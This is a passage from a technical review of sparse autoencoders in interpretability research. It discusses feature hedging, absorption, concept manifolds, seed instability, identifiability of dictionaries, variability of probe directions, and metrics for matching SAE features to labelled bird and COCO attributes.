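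If the correlation were −0.6 instead, the difference of means would be $d_1 - 0.6\,d_2$, and the negative weight on $d_2$ would lower the unpenalised coverage to 0.74 even with the correct atoms.

### Feature hedging

An SAE with too few features can also mix correlated concepts. If it has a single feature and a weak sparsity penalty, the atom with the lowest reconstruction error is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. In the example above, this direction is $d_1 + d_2$. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this mixing "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

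One experiment used SAEs with a single feature, trained on two concepts whose directions were at right angles. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and the experiment varied how often the second appeared with it.

| Second concept present, with / without the first | What the atom contained |
|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | the first concept only |
| 20% / 0% | the first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
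| 20% / 10% | the first, plus some of the second unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| 10% / 20% | the first, minus some of the second, even with a strong penalty |

The quarter in the second row matches the first principal component for these frequencies. Even in the first row, the second concept did not vanish, because the decoder bias absorbed its average strength. When the SAE had two features, it learned both concepts correctly whether they were positively or negatively correlated, so correlation alone is not enough to cause hedging. An SAE with exactly two features also has no spare feature for a combined atom.

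Nobody knows how many concepts a real network represents, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now has its own feature, it should lose that part. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

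In one case, a single added feature learned to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old atom whose component along the new direction fell most belonged to a feature for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. This fits the explanation, since the two concepts often occur together.

Hedging may also affect Rocchi and colleagues' default dictionaries, which have at most 4,096 atoms, but the threshold for a language model may not apply to image networks.

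### Feature absorption

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another. Every photograph of a zebra shows stripes, so an SAE can activate one fewer feature by including stripes in its zebra atom and leaving the stripes feature inactive on zebras. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) demonstrated this with four synthetic concepts at right angles and an SAE with four features. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all of them.

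The researchers then made concept 1, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with concept 0, present in 25%. The atom for concept 0 remained correct, but its feature no longer responded when concept 1 was present. The atom for concept 1 became the sum of both concepts' directions. This reduced the average number of active features for these two concepts from 0.30 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. The two concepts that stayed independent were unaffected. Comparing concept 0's direction with its atom would not reveal that its feature stops responding when concept 1 is present.

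Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of one SAE seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. The atom of feature 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction. Setting it to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers removed the probe direction from the feature's atom before setting the feature to zero.

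They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main features for that letter were inactive, and a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for two other language models. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out words for which several features absorb the letter together and cases in which the main feature is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17, where the model has already moved the information about the first letter to another position.

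Widening a dictionary tends to reduce hedging and increase absorption. The small inner dictionaries in Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso balanced the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with three equally common specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. When the three had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them.

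In a later benchmark with correlated and nested concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions and detected their presence better than four other designs, even though they reconstructed activations poorly. The SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 true directions, so none of them could represent every concept.

### When a shared direction is cheaper

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when nested concepts should collapse into one feature. They use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which specific concepts such as apple and pear disappear into a shared "fruit" direction. Each specific concept has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared, $r_i$ is its own part, and all these vectors are at right angles. If $k$ specific concepts are present and each active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda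 k$ and rebuild the activation perfectly. A single shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two concepts present and 0.33 with four. With only one present, a shared feature never saves anything.

The formula was correct in all 30 synthetic settings, but this test only compared the losses of the two strategies. Trained SAEs switched between the strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they learned a mixture of shared and specific atoms.

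The researchers also examined SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of words from the WordNet dictionary. For each family, they measured how much better the atoms matched the general word than the specific ones. This difference followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 for families not used to design the test. These are partial correlations that control for family size, which had dominated the measure they originally planned to use. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce the result. But adding the general direction to the activations affected the model's output about as much as adding a specific one, so the experiment does not show that the general concept has its own atom.

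### Independence between neighbouring patches

An SAE trained on image patches encodes each patch separately, and its loss is the sum of the losses for the patches. Shuffling the patches of a photograph does not change this sum. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that this is equivalent to assuming that the codes of different patches are independent:

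$$P(z_1, \dots, z_p) = P(z_1)\,P(z_2)\cdots P(z_p).$$

The researchers show that the assumption is wrong for DINOv2. A patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same photograph. The loss allows an SAE to use the same feature across a whole object but does not reward it for doing so. The researchers argue that concepts therefore become fragmented, with holes in the area where a feature should be active.

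Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the code of patch $i$ into a smooth part $u_i$ and a local part $r_i$, and adds a term to the loss that includes

$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \left( \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 - \lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2 \right),$$

where the sum covers pairs of neighbouring patches and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of each pair. This encourages the smooth parts of neighbours to agree and their local parts to differ. A further penalty on the size of the local parts keeps the loss from falling without limit. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbours alone, without seeing the patch itself, and then uses the local part to explain what remains.

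The researchers compared Spatial-SAE with ordinary SAEs on synthetic images, in 300 matched runs for each of four designs. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE was better.

| | Matching true directions | Detecting active concepts (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

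The average win rate for matching true directions is 96%, but a win rate does not measure the size of the improvement. Adding the spatial term to the two-part model raised F1 by at most 6.9 percentage points. The synthetic images did not follow the method's assumptions exactly, but they combined smooth and local concepts, which favours a model built for both.

On real DINOv2 activations, Mencattini and colleagues compared the best feature for each labelled type of object or region with a linear probe. For TopK, the feature's F1 score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's. Reconstruction was worse, especially for details that change from patch to patch. The ordinary SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and by 0.37 for the finest. They consider this loss acceptable because concepts mostly extend over larger areas. Grass and ceilings do, but a bird's eye may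 fit into a single patch.

This kind of independence doesn't directly affect Rocchi and colleagues' results, because their SAEs receive only one activation per photograph. For ViT and DINOv2, that activation comes from a special token that summarises the image.

### Labels that vary only between species

The CUB labels depend on each other much more strongly. Rocchi and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, give every photograph of a species the same labels, so the 168 labels occur in at most 200 combinations, one per species.

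This makes accidental correlations between attributes larger. Two unrelated attributes typically have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{200} = 0.07$, compared with 0.013 if 5,994 photographs were labelled independently. The 168 attributes form 14,028 pairs, and the largest chance correlation among them would be roughly 0.28, compared with 0.05 under independent labelling. Real biological relations between attributes add to these chance correlations.

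An SAE could also appear to encode the attributes when it only encodes species. If it had one feature for each of the 200 species and no others, a linear regression on these features would predict all 168 species-level labels perfectly. The $R^2$ of Rocchi and colleagues would be only somewhat lower. It uses the CBM's scores, which can vary within a species, but the CBM learned to reproduce the species-level labels.

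Species-level labels also make absorption possible, because each species implies all of its attributes. A feature for one striped species could include stripes in its atom, leaving the general feature for striped bellies inactive on those birds.

The problem is more extreme on ImageNet, where Rocchi and colleagues assign 3,545 concepts to 1,000 classes in the same way. At most 1,000 of the label columns can be linearly independent, so the labels of at least 2,545 concepts are exact weighted sums of other concepts' labels.

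### Controls for correlated concepts

The most direct control is balanced data. If a researcher chooses photographs so that concept 2 is equally common with and without concept 1, the difference of means in the worked example becomes $d_1$. This requires examples of every combination, so it works for correlated concepts but not for nested ones, since there are no zebras without stripes and the word "short" always starts with S. Editing a photograph to add or remove one attribute, as Pahde and colleagues did with their birds, can supply combinations that do not occur naturally.

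Conditional directions need no resampling. The researcher calculates one difference of means among photographs that have concept 2 and another among those that don't, then averages them. Both differences equal $d_1$ in the example. With more concepts, the researcher can instead use a regression that predicts the activation from all the labels at once. Neither method can compare photographs within a species if they all have the same labels, so returning to the original labels for each photograph would help, despite their errors.

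Partial correlations apply the same idea to activity. Suppose that a feature tracks only concept 2, with a correlation of 0.9. It will also have a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ with concept 1. Its partial correlation with concept 1 is

$$\frac{0.54 - 0.9 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.9^2)(1 - 0.6^2)}} = 0,$$

which correctly shows that the feature contains no further information about concept 1. The combined feature for $d_1 + d_2$ still has a partial correlation of 0.71 with each concept, since it depends on both.

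With 200 species, a researcher can control for only a limited number of attributes. Adjusting for all 167 other attributes would leave only about 31 degrees of freedom, so the estimates would be very noisy. It is more practical to control for the few attributes most correlated with the one of interest.

Fitting the regression on 150 species and testing it on the other 50 is a useful further check on $R^2$. Features that each respond to a single species won't improve predictions for the new species, but a feature for striped bellies should still work.

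## The assumption of one direction per concept and one correct dictionary

The cosine between a concept direction and an SAE atom is easiest to interpret if the concept has a single direction and there is one correct dictionary for the SAE to learn. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the cosine can be low even when the SAE is good and the labels are accurate.

### What each SAE design can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that an encoder's design limits which concepts its features can represent. After the linear step, most encoders pick the nearest code in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all non-negative codes, and for TopK, only those with at most $K$ active features. The allowed set determines the shape of the region where a feature is active, and a feature can represent a concept cleanly only if this region fits the concept's activations.

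| Encoder | Region where a feature is active | What concepts have to be like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | one side of a flat boundary | separable from everything else by a flat boundary |
| TopK | a union of pyramids that start at one point | separable by angle, all with the same number of dimensions |

A concept can lie along a direction and still not meet the ReLU's requirement. Suppose a network places plain, faintly striped and boldly striped bellies at 0, 1 and 2 along one direction. Any ReLU feature that is active on faint stripes is then also active on plain bellies or bold stripes, and a linear probe for "faint stripes" has the same problem. TopK doesn't help here because, ignoring biases, which $K$ features are most active depends only on an activation's direction, not its length. TopK's second requirement comes from its fixed $K$, which allows the same number of active features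 for a concept that varies in six dimensions as for one that varies in 60.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. A feature that is active on the whole cluster and on two others of the same size would score 0.5. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $K$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for the larger clusters.

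The researchers also built SpaDE, an SAE without these two requirements. Each SpaDE feature has a point in activation space, and its activity depends on how close the activation is to that point. SpaDE separated both two-dimensional clusters perfectly. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, its best features were more specific to single classes than those of the other designs, with perfect F1 scores for a few classes such as "French horn".

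The artificial tests favour SpaDE because they contain the two properties it was designed for. Their concepts were also all mutually exclusive, unlike bird attributes. More generally, two SAE designs can find different concepts in the same network without either being badly trained. SpaDE would also need a different comparison with probes, because its encoder vectors are points, and the cosine between a probe and a point has no clear meaning.

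### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call such curves and surfaces concept manifolds. In their model, an activation is a sum of points on several manifolds,

$$a = f_1(m_1) + f_2(m_2) + \dots,$$

where $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, such as "Wednesday", and $f_i(m_i)$ is the vector for that position. An ordinary concept direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. In layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found smooth shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

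An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms rebuilds every point. The group has no more atoms than the flat space around the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate almost entirely different features.
- In dilution, the sets of active features overlap, but no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

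Bhalla and colleagues prove that $k$ atoms can capture a manifold if they span its $k$-dimensional space, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle. However, spanning allows negative weights. With non-negative codes, two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, so a full circle around the decoder bias needs three atoms.

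In synthetic data with 48 manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features per input, while fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. Tests of five SAE designs on Llama showed dilution, as adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even when there were already many more features than dimensions. Most of these SAEs represented calendar years with features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, along with features for the decade.

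Cosine similarities between atoms did not show which features belonged to the same manifold. How often features were active together indicated this much better, though the test covered only three manifolds with three features each.

A circle makes it easy to calculate what a single supervised direction captures. Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius one around the origin, and let $u$ be the vector to Wednesday. The other six days average to $-u/6$, so the difference of means for Wednesday is $\frac{7}{6}u$. The dot products with $u$ are:

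| Wednesday | Tuesday, Thursday | Monday, Friday | Sunday, Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

A threshold on this reading identifies Wednesday perfectly, but the reading is the same for Tuesday and Thursday and captures only half of the circle's variance. The direction is also poor for writing, because adding $\frac{7}{6}u$ to Monday gives a point outside the circle whose direction is closer to Tuesday's than to Wednesday's.

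An SAE with three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct the whole circle. Depending on how the atoms are rotated, the one closest to $u$ is between 0 and 60 degrees away, so the best match for Wednesday has a cosine between 0.5 and 1. Coverage without a penalty is 1 for every rotation. The colour attributes in CUB could raise the same problem if image networks also represent colours on a curved surface.

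### One concept with several directions

A concept may also have different directions in different kinds of input. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP and three similar models of images and text. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions. For each of 65 object categories, they found the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished the category, and compared their atoms. The mean cosine distance was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Training the SAEs separately explains only part of this gap, because atoms from two SAEs trained on the same kind of input were closer together.

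Training one SAE on both kinds of input therefore favours learning two atoms per concept. Lee and colleagues prove that this minimises the reconstruction loss when concepts are very sparse and independent and the dictionary is large enough. If two equally common directions with a cosine of 0.49 shared an atom, the best atom would point halfway between them, and the reconstruction would lose about a quarter of their squared length. Lee and colleagues instead train a separate SAE on each kind of input and match the features afterwards, which improved both reconstruction and text-to-image search. If a CBM takes its concept directions from text, an SAE trained on images could contain every concept and still match those directions poorly.

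A concept's direction can also differ between kinds of image. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether the change from two to three has the same direction for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They paired each image of "two" with a similar image of "three" of the same kind and subtracted the activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference for the same kind of image or for another kind.

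| Type of network | Cosine, same kind of image | Cosine, different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on class labels | 0.45–0.59 | at most 0.05 |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 |
| SigLIP, a similar model | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 |

The cosines are low partly because individual differences are noisy. Dividing each score by the score the same test images get with a direction from their own kind of image roughly corrects for this. After this correction, SigLIP's directions for dots and spheres have a cosine of about 0.7, and its directions for dots and digits have a cosine of about 0.26.

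Almost all of the 46 networks had a consistent direction within one kind of image. The direction carried over to another kind more often than expected by chance in 47% of cases for "two to three", 82% for "ancient to modern" and 18% for "dry to wet". Networks with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to share them more across kinds.

Two of the three networks in Rocchi and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, were trained on class labels, so their concepts may be fragmented in this way. Suppose that "striped" has one direction for zebras and another, at right angles, for shirts. A difference-of-means direction computed from an equal mixture of striped zebras and shirts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. An SAE with one atom for each direction would look like a mediocre match, even though a combination of the two atoms gives the supervised direction exactly.

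### Different seeds, different features

SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features if they use different random seeds, which set their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features by a strict criterion that covers both encoder vectors and atoms. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while more features or more active features reduced it.

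Many of the features not shared between runs still had accurate verbal descriptions. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find, and a labelled concept may lack a match just because of the random seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had an atom with a cosine of 0.7 or more to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. This is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's criterion because it ignores the encoder vectors. The results depended strongly on the SAE design:

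| | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. More training made more features stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

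The instability seems to arise partly because different sets of atoms can be equivalent. In a synthetic test, 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. Different runs nearly always found the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The SAEs recovered much of the plane but represented it with different atoms, just as the three atoms for a circle can be rotated. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also occupied similar subspaces. However, these subspaces were not small. Their effective dimension was about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

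Rocchi and colleagues average scores over three seeds, which reduces noise but does not show whether the same atoms match a concept in each run. It would be more informative to record how often the best match for "striped belly" reappears in other runs, and whether the concept direction lies in a subspace that the runs share.

Archetypal SAEs address the problem by making each atom a weighted average of real activations, which keeps atoms out of parts of the space that the data never reach. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that this makes atoms more similar across runs. The restriction rules out some dictionaries but may still allow several, and stable atoms are not necessarily the right ones. In Rocchi and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the archetypal SAE matched the bird attributes only slightly better than the TopK SAE.

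### Feature splitting and atomic features

Dictionaries also change with size. A small SAE may have one feature for stripes, while a larger one has separate features for striped bellies, striped wings and striped tails. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it lowers the best single-feature match for a general concept. Suppose four specific atoms each combine the stripes direction with an equally long component of their own, and these components are at right angles to the stripes direction and to each other. Each atom has a cosine of 0.71 with the stripes direction, but their sum has a cosine of 0.89.

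If features kept splitting forever, no dictionary size would be correct. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists and that larger SAEs find more of them. They assume that each activation is exactly a non-negative sum of at most $K$ of $M$ atomic directions, and that these directions are distinct enough that the code can be recovered. If every combination of $K$ features also occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can rebuild all activations with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features.

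Real SAEs are usually too small to hold all the atomic features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atomic feature $i$ is present, with the features ordered from most to least common. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ features recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \geq C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

for some constant $C$. Common features should therefore appear first and then remain in all larger dictionaries. The proof assumes that no feature almost always occurs together with another.

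The tests used two models that turn texts into vectors, and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries, as a feature for words that start with "a" did. It was active on 96% of words that start with "ab" in the smallest SAE, but on only 24% in the SAE with 2,048 features, because a separate "ab" feature had absorbed part of the general direction. The largest SAEs recovered the general feature alongside the specific ones. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so too strict a limit on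 active features may cause much of the splitting.

These results are consistent with the findings about seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that the least active features were the least likely to reappear, and larger dictionaries add mostly rare features. But the persistence of common features is only indirect evidence for atomic features, and about 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist.

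Even if atomic features exist, nested concepts need not have unique directions. If feature $j$ is present only when feature $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

$$z_i d_i + z_j d_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\, d_i + z_j (d_j - \lambda d_i).$$

Each of the two features is active on exactly the same inputs on both sides. With $\lambda = 1$ and orthogonal unit-length atoms, the new direction for $j$ has a cosine of only 0.71 with the old one. Peng and colleagues' theorem for nested concepts therefore covers when features are active, not the directions of their atoms. For a concept like "zebra", which implies stripes, comparing activity is safer than comparing directions.

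### When a dictionary is identifiable

Nelson and colleagues avoid the question of which features are real and ask only whether training gives the same answer twice. They call an SAE design nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two training runs satisfy

$$\lVert f(a) - \Pi f'(a) \rVert \leq \varepsilon_z, \qquad \lVert D - D'\Pi^\top \rVert \leq \varepsilon_D$$

for small $\varepsilon_z$ and $\varepsilon_D$. Here $f$ and $f'$ are the encoders, $D$ and $D'$ contain the atoms as columns, and $\Pi$ reorders the features and may flip their signs.

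The definition covers codes as well as atoms because a stable dictionary can still allow several codes for the same activation. For example, if four atoms lie in a plane at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, an activation at 45 degrees can be written with two active features as a weighted sum of either the atoms at 30 and 60 degrees or those at 0 and 90 degrees.

A classical condition rules out such ambiguity. The restricted isometry property requires

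$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \leq \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \leq (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$, which means that any small group of atoms is nearly at right angles. Checking this is hopeless in practice, since there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues require it only for groups of features that are active on one or the other of two actual inputs. For a group $S$ of atoms of length one, their measure of how far it falls short is equivalent to

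$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \neq j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

which is 0 if all the atoms in the group are at right angles.

Low reconstruction error and this weaker condition provably make both atoms and codes nearly identifiable if the active features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. For example, two inputs must sometimes share exactly one feature. Nested concepts violate this requirement, because two photographs that share "zebra" also share "stripes".

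In the experiments, two SAEs could have similar atoms but quite different codes. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between their sets of active features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.40. With 40 features active in each run, about 23 were active in both. When compared with labelled concepts, two SAEs could therefore have similar cosines but give quite different results for individual photographs.

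The remedies worked much better on synthetic data than on real networks. The most elaborate SAE combined signed codes, a penalty on $R(S)$ and an encoder that refines the code in several steps. Its overlap reached 0.997 on the simpler synthetic data but only 0.375 on Pythia and 0.356 on DINOv2, both lower than TopK's. Without the multi-step encoder, the overlap was 0.526 on Pythia and 0.585 on DINOv2, both higher than TopK's.

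### How far supervised directions move

Concept directions learned from labels also vary, and the easiest source of variation to control is the random choice of comparison pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept activation vector (CAV) falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random pictures grows, so using four times as many halves the typical error. The same holds for the difference of means. But this analysis keeps the concept pictures fixed, so the CAV converges to a direction that still depends on them.

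When examples are scarce, the direction a probe finds depends on how it is trained. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 objects on ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with each object and 50 without it. There were far more dimensions than pictures, so every probe separated its training pictures perfectly. Many other directions would have done so too, and without a penalty on large weights, the optimisation algorithm determines which one is chosen. In a two-dimensional test by Pahde and colleagues, a classifier's direction also changed with the random seed, while the pattern-based direction stayed correct.

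Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any pictures of the concept. For "horse", the positive examples were pictures without horses that the normal probe had mistaken for horse pictures. On average, these probes identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal probes, and their directions had a cosine of 0.62 with those of the normal probes. For comparison, the normal probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. A large part of a probe's direction may therefore represent the concept's usual surroundings.

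Changing the dataset can move a direction even further. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), probes for an object's orientation trained on two different datasets had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show that a CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the image, so examples with stripes on the left may give a direction for "stripes on the left".

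A low cosine between two probes does not always mean that they read different things. The weights $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have a cosine of −0.6, but if the second number never varies, their readings differ only by a constant. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

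which is the correlation between the two readings. The study trained probes for true and false statements on different kinds of text. The corrected cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another kind of text, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100, so most of each probe's weights had little effect on its readings.

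Writing directions are similarly ambiguous if researchers judge them only by their effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many geometrically different vectors changed the behaviour of two language models in the same way.

Differences between probes trained for the same concept limit how closely any feature can match them. Suppose two probes for the same concept, trained on separate datasets, have a cosine of $r$. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{r}$ with the direction they share. For the orientation probes, $r = 0.20$, so a feature whose encoder vector pointed exactly along the shared direction would have a cosine of only 0.45 with either probe.

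## Testing matched features against annotations and interventions

A feature can have a well-matched atom, or activity that correlates with a concept, and still behave wrongly. A feature that represents "striped belly" should be active on photographs of striped bellies and inactive on others. It should also respond when someone changes only the belly in a photograph. Klotz and colleagues developed a measure for each of these expectations.

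### Matching activity with labels

Klotz and colleagues reduce each feature's activity to 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), so that they can compare it with yes-or-no labels. If $y_a$ lists the labels of attribute $a$ over all photographs and $b_j$ the binarised activity of feature $j$, the best single feature is

$$j^*_a = \arg\max_j F_1(y_a, b_j).$$

Precision is the share of feature-activating photographs that have the attribute, and recall is the share of photographs with the attribute that activate the feature. The researchers call this one-to-one matching, but it is a best-match rule because several attributes can be matched to the same feature.

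Being active when the attribute is absent does not raise a feature's F1 score, though it can raise its absolute correlation. The researchers deliberately discard activation strength by binarising, because they consider a feature insufficiently disentangled if it distinguishes several concepts only by how strongly it is active.

To handle concepts that are split across features, they also match each attribute with a small group of features. The group counts as active if at least one of its members is active. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the group one feature at a time:

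1. Choose the feature that best matches the photographs still to be explained.
2. Remove the photographs on which this feature is active from those still to be explained.
3. Repeat until the group's F1 score stops improving or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

For step 1, the researchers recommend a score that gives more weight to precision ($P$) than to recall ($R$):

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

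Suppose that photographs 1 to 5 out of ten show striped bellies, and that there are three features:

| | Active on photographs | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 to 7 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Feature B | 1 to 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Feature C | 4 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The algorithm first chooses B, which leaves photographs 4 and 5 uncovered. It then chooses C, which matches these two exactly. The group is active on photographs 1 to 5 and has a perfect $F_1$ score, so the algorithm stops. If it had used $F_1$ in step 1, it would have chosen A and stopped at a score of 0.83, because A is already active on all five photographs. Precision matters more than recall because later features can add missing photographs but cannot remove wrong ones.

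The overall matching score is the average F1 over all attributes, and some of it comes from chance. A feature that is active on every photograph has an F1 score of $2p/(1+p)$ for an attribute present in a fraction $p$ of them, which is 0.18 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.67 for $p = 0.5$. Chance matches are also more likely in larger dictionaries, and the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score.

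### Photographs that differ in one attribute

A feature can match a label because it represents something that usually appears with the concept. In one SAE trained on everyday photographs, the best feature for "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in only one attribute or object.

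For the bird pairs, called synCUB, an image generator received a photograph to edit and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute. It was told to change only that attribute, for example the breast pattern from solid to spotted, and to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. The second set, synCOCO, uses everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Its edits only remove objects, because adding them can produce unnatural pictures, such as a car in a dining room.

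| | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Attributes or objects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB | 3,063 | 2,933 | 43 |
| synCOCO | 9,000 | 2,534 | 79 |

A classifier flagged doubtful edits for the researchers to inspect. They also inspected every synCOCO pair they kept, but not the synCUB bird pairs that the classifier had passed. In a blind check of 150 of those synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the rest may be faulty.

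The perturbation score, which they call TAPAScore, uses the feature groups found by matching on the original photographs. Let $g$ be 1 if any feature in an attribute's group is active and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the response is the value of $g$ after the edit minus its value before. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average response for the attributes that the edits add and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average for those they remove, then

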